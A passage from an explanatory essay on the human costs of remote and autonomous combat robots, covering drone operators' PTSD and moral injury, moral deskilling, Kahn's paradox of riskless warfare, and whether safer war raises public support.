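| Armies lose the skill of moral judgement | Argued, though researchers have measured the loss of other skills |
| Soldiers who face no risk lose the right to kill | Argued, and no measurement could settle it |
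| The public supports war more readily | Measured, with conflicting results |

### Moral injury and post-traumatic stress

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is mainly a reaction to the threat of death or serious injury. An infantryman who survived an ambush may have flashbacks and jump at loud noises years later. Moral injury is lasting distress from doing, or failing to prevent, something one believes is wrong. Its typical symptoms are guilt, shame and a loss of trust in oneself or other people.

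The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term "moral injury" after treating Vietnam veterans, and used it for betrayal by somebody in authority. According to *Moral injury research at a crossroads*, researchers widened it in 2009 to cover a person's own violent acts and those they witnessed. The act doesn't have to be illegal. *The role of measurement in moral injury care* points out that soldiers can follow the rules of engagement and still feel they have broken their own moral code.

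PTSD and moral injury often occur together. In a study of Ukrainians three years into the full-scale war, the correlation between them was 0.47 to 0.58, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2026). Differences in one statistically account for roughly a fifth to a third of the differences in the other, so a person can easily have one without the other. Most of the available rates are for PTSD because it is a formal diagnosis and moral injury isn't.

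### Drone crews far from the front

*Remote Warfare with Intimate Consequences* (Norrholm, Maples-Keller and colleagues) puts the share of American drone pilots with PTSD at about 4 to 6 per cent. Older studies found about 1 per cent or less. Part of the increase may come from a change in the definition of PTSD, which now covers traumatic events that people see on a screen as part of their job.

Estimates of PTSD among troops who came back from Iraq and Afghanistan run from 4 to 18 per cent. These figures show that distance doesn't remove the risk, but they come from separate studies with different methods, so they don't show that a drone pilot is as likely to develop PTSD as an infantryman.

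Findings from the US Air Force differ on whether drone crews have worse mental health than the crews of ordinary aircraft. Norrholm and colleagues conclude that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms. But Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, cites a study by Otto and Webber that found no significant difference in diagnoses between the two kinds of pilot. Kieffer and Stahlman, who covered the years 2003 to 2019, found that both kinds of pilot had fewer mental health problems than people in other Air Force jobs, and that drone support staff had about as many as those people. Pilots may hide symptoms from military doctors because a diagnosis can stop them from flying, which would lower the rates in medical records more than in anonymous questionnaires.

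None of these studies compares operators with infantry who do the same job in person, which would be the most useful comparison for ground forces.

Two of the cases that Norrholm and colleagues describe show how the harm can happen. "Tom" guided a missile onto a house, then saw a wounded man carry out a motionless toddler over his shoulder. He had nightmares, felt strong guilt, and avoided birthday parties and cookouts. "Jane" never took part in a strike. She investigated drone accidents and mistaken killings, which meant watching the same footage over and over, and after three years she developed symptoms. She told her therapist that she couldn't have PTSD because she had only watched videos. Treatment helped her within a few months.

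Jane's case matters for fully autonomous forces too, because if a robot kills the wrong person, somebody will have to watch the recording to find out why.

Israeli Air Force psychologists found less distress when they gave questionnaires to 41 drone operators, most of whom had seen battlefield scenes on their screens (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016, *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*). The operators' average scores for depression and anxiety were well below the level that suggests a disorder. But an average can hide a few people who are very ill, and operators may not be frank with their own air force.

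Congress has ordered a study of PTSD, moral injury and burnout among American drone crews, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. The study may provide better data.

### Operators in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone operators work under very different conditions. They are near the front, the enemy hunts them, and they are defending their own country. For *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life*, Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia (2026) interviewed 39 veterans who had operated drones in the combat area, 32 of whom had carried out strikes.

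The researchers found no grounds to conclude that striking the enemy had, by itself, done the operators much psychological harm. Many veterans felt satisfaction or even euphoria after a successful strike, because it protected their comrades. They found it much harder to watch without being able to help. One had guided assault groups whose members he lived with, and felt that their lives depended entirely on him. Another described flying low over bodies to work out which of his friends he was looking at.

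Working through a screen rarely made the war feel unreal, partly because operators could hear the infantry on the radio. But it could make killing easier. A former infantryman said that shooting someone with a rifle had been far more frightening. Others went numb or stopped thinking of Russian soldiers as human. One veteran said killing had become "just… work" after he went from anger to excitement to apathy.

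This numbness may have protected these men, or it may be an early sign of injury. Skorokhod and colleagues interviewed only people who had left the military within the past two years, so they would have missed problems that appear later. They also avoided detailed questions about traumatic events, which was considerate but probably hid some of the harm. All the veterans had volunteered to fight, and the study excluded those whose injuries left them needing constant care. The study reports signs of moral injury in some veterans but gives no rates.

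Nine leading drone pilots told the Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026) that they sleep well. They were competing in a drone contest, so they are not a typical sample. Nobody seems to have published rates of PTSD or moral injury for the operators of Ukraine's ground robots. These operators may do better than drone pilots, because most of them deliver supplies, or they may do worse when they lose contact with a robot carrying a wounded soldier.

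### Would full autonomy spare soldiers this?

Some writers expect autonomous weapons to protect soldiers' minds, because if a machine makes the decision to kill, fewer people have to live with having made it. Scharre thinks this would presumably reduce moral injury, though he doubts that anyone should hand over that burden. Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar treat that reduction as a moral reason to use the machines. Others agree that soldiers would feel less but consider this a danger, because people who feel nothing about killing may kill more.

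Alexander, a US Navy officer, thinks both sides are too quick to assume that the soldier will feel detached. He argues that people become "enmeshed" with the machines they fight alongside, and so may suffer moral injury from what a machine does by itself. He makes three arguments:

1. The philosopher Bruno Latour held that a person and a tool act as one unit. A marine doesn't blame the rifle for a death, and the operator of an autonomous weapon may not blame the weapon.
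2. Soldiers form bonds with robots. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named theirs, held funerals for some, and occasionally risked their own lives to protect one.
3. People feel guilty about harm they couldn't control. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child who runs into the road. He did nothing wrong, but he will feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he didn't.

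The lorry driver is the most convincing of these, because almost everyone recognises the feeling. A lieutenant who sends out a robot that kills a child has more reason for guilt than the driver, because he chose to send it. The bomb-disposal stories are weaker evidence, because they show that soldiers grieve for robots, not that they feel guilty about what robots do. A soldier who is fond of a robot might make excuses for it. Latour's theory describes how people and tools act together, but it doesn't predict who will feel guilty afterwards.

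Alexander calls his article a "theoretical exploration" and has no data on people who have used such weapons. There is no such data behind the rival claims either. All three claims could be true of different soldiers, or of the same soldier at different times. For example, a soldier might feel nothing during the war and a great deal ten years later.

The Ukrainian interviews give some indirect support to Alexander. If helplessness hurts operators more than striking does, full autonomy could remove the part of the job they cope with best and leave the part they find hardest. A soldier who watches his robot attack a surrendering man and can't stop it in time is about as helpless as an operator who watches his friends die. An army could avoid this by leaving the robots unwatched, but then nobody would notice the mistake.

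### Losing the skill of judgement

In 2013 the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned of moral deskilling in armies. Like Aristotle, she thinks people acquire good judgement by practice. A sergeant, for example, learns when to hold fire by facing that decision many times while other people correct him. If machines make most of these decisions, eventually nobody will be left who can teach young soldiers to make them.

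Nobody appears to have tested this on soldiers, but there is some evidence from other professions. A 2025 study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without the AI, the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one precancerous growth was 28 per cent before its introduction and 22 per cent after. The study was observational, so something else, such as the mix of patients, may have changed at the same time.

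In a 2014 experiment, airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly adequate. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the map display. This fits fairly well with Vallor's argument, which concerns judgement rather than marksmanship.

Still, finding a growth is a different skill from deciding whether to spare a man. Soldiers also practise moral judgement outside combat, for example when they deal with prisoners or with one another. Alexander quotes the writer Christian Brose, who expects machines to take over technical work and give soldiers more time for ethical questions. That is possible, but armies usually find other uses for the time they save. Alexander recommends more training in ethics. Simulators could help, as they help pilots prepare for engine failures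 that most never face, though soldiers in a simulator don't feel real fear or anger.

Remote control preserves more of this practice, but the operator still may not be the one who judges. The Ukrainian veterans said that the unit or the brigade usually made decisions about strikes near civilians. That may well have protected civilians, but it also gave operators less practice in making such decisions.

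### The paradox of riskless warfare

The legal scholar Paul Kahn argued in *The Paradox of Riskless Warfare* that an army which can kill without danger to itself undermines its own right to kill. His argument is roughly this:

1. Many enemy soldiers are not personally guilty of anything, and some are conscripts.
2. Soldiers may kill each other anyway because each side threatens the other.
3. An army that faces no risk isn't under threat from the soldiers it kills.
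4. Such an army is no longer fighting a war in the moral sense, and should follow rules more like those of the police.

Kahn puts the second step more vividly in a passage from Library of Social Science's *War Between Corporate Subjects* (2015): "it is the willingness to die that creates the license to kill".

The fourth step would change a lot. Police officers may normally shoot only someone who is about to hurt somebody, and must make an arrest if they can. Under such rules, robots couldn't attack soldiers asleep in a trench.

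One objection is that soldiers have always killed people who couldn't hurt them. Snipers shoot cooks, and gunners shell men they will never see. Kahn can reply that only the armies as a whole have to put each other at risk, and a gunner's comrades in the infantry are in danger even if he isn't. But then his argument applies to very few wars, and not to the one in Ukraine, where Russian forces kill soldiers and civilians every day and operators are priority targets.

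The philosopher Jeff McMahan rejects the second step. In his view, soldiers lose their right not to be attacked because they share responsibility for an unjust threat, not because they and their enemies endanger each other. This seems right. A police officer behind bulletproof glass may shoot a gunman who is firing at hostages, even though the gunman can't hurt the officer. Likewise, a Ukrainian operator doesn't lose the right to defend a village when he moves to a deeper bunker. McMahan's view also implies that soldiers who fight an unjust war don't gain a right to kill by risking their lives.

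Part of Kahn's argument is still useful, though. An army in no danger has fewer excuses for killing people it could capture, because a robot's operator can usually wait.

Protecting soldiers can also put civilians in more danger. The deaths of 18 American soldiers in Somalia had hurt the Clinton administration politically, and during NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo it gave almost absolute priority to avoiding American losses. McMahan notes that NATO pilots flew too high for Serbian guns to reach them and lost no one to enemy action, but couldn't identify targets as accurately as from lower down. A ground robot doesn't have to make this trade-off, since it can get close without putting soldiers at risk. But an enemy who can't reach any soldiers might attack civilians instead.

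### Does safety make war more popular?

Walsh quotes the military analyst Peter Singer, who worries that politicians will use force more readily once they can avoid the "condolence letter" to a dead soldier's family. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) explains the economic version of this worry. Both sides expect losses in a war, so they can usually find a deal they prefer to fighting. If they expect smaller losses, there are fewer such deals.

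Suppose two countries are arguing over territory worth 100 to each of them, and the stronger country would win a war 60 per cent of the time. War would do 20 worth of damage to each. The stronger country expects to gain 60 − 20 = 40 by fighting, so it will accept any deal that gives it more than 40. The weaker country expects 40 − 20 = 20, so it will give up as much as 80. Any deal that gives the stronger country between 40 and 80 is better than war for both.

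If robots reduce the stronger country's cost to 5, it will want at least 55. The range of possible deals shrinks from 40 points to 25, which makes it easier to miss a deal by mistake. The weaker country may also have to give up more even without a war. But if the robots also raise the weaker country's cost from 20 to 35, it will give up as much as 95, and the range is 40 points wide again, so reducing one side's cost of war doesn't always make war more likely.

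Survey experiments have tested whether the public reacts as Singer fears. In one that Lawfare described, Walsh asked people to rate their support for various attacks. Some read about a drone strike, and others about a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties. The expected American casualties lowered support, but expected civilian deaths from a drone strike seemed to lower it more. In later experiments, Walsh and Schulzke found that drones had "important but nuanced" effects on Americans' support for using force.

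Walsh then helped cast doubt on the idea that drones themselves raise support. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones when a mission is especially dangerous for troops, so people who read about a drone strike may imagine a different kind of conflict, not just a different weapon. In three new experiments, participants read that the weather had determined whether the military used drones or ground troops, and support was about the same for both.

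This is decent evidence that Americans don't favour an attack simply because a drone carries it out. It is weaker evidence about a long war, because a survey about a single attack can't reproduce the effect of years of mounting casualties. In Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan, support fell as American casualties rose. Robots may do more to prolong wars than to start them. Leaders may also react more strongly to casualties than voters do, as the Clinton administration did after Somalia.

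Risking fewer soldiers makes good wars easier as well as bad ones. A government that refuses to send soldiers to stop a massacre might agree to send robots.

People are much more suspicious of weapons that choose their own targets. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries around the end of 2020, about six in ten people opposed them and about a fifth supported them. That was before the full-scale war in Ukraine and before most people had used a chatbot, so opinion may well have changed. Opposition also depends on the circumstances. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect American troops.

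Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, surveyed students at American war colleges in 2023 and found that officers could support adopting AI-enabled weapons without trusting them. They may simply fear that the enemy will adopt such weapons first. Support without trust is not a good sign for supervision, since an army needs officers who will act on their distrust when a machine is wrong.

### How much do these costs matter?

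For soldiers, the lives saved by using robots almost certainly matter more than the psychological harm to operators. Suppose an infantry assault would kill 6 of 30 soldiers, and 30 operators in shelters could do the same job with robots. If 6 per cent of the operators developed PTSD, about two people would have it. Some of the surviving infantrymen would develop it too, and doctors can often treat it. Even if the rate among operators were several times higher, most people would choose the robots, though the risk of moral injury is a reason to look after the operators.

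The comparison for an army is harder, because moral deskilling would harm people later and elsewhere. If officers lose the ability to recognise a bad strike, most of the victims will be civilians. But an army can keep training people, and would give up much less by doing so than by going back to fighting without machines.

Robots could cause more deaths than they prevent if they make a country more willing to go to war. Suppose a war would kill 1,000 of a country's own soldiers and 2,000 other people if it sent infantry, but 100 of its own soldiers and the same 2,000 others if it sent robots. Robots would reduce the total from 3,000 deaths to 2,100. But if they also made such wars more than 43 per cent more likely, for example by raising the chance from 10 per cent to 15 per cent, the expected number of deaths would rise. The country's own losses would still fall sharply, so its voters might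 never notice the increase.

There is no good estimate of how much robots raise the chance of war, and the survey experiments suggest that the effect on public opinion may be small. The worry also applies mainly to countries that can choose whether to fight. Ukraine didn't choose this war, and refusing to use robots would not have prevented it. For its soldiers, the robots mostly mean fewer trips across the kill zone.
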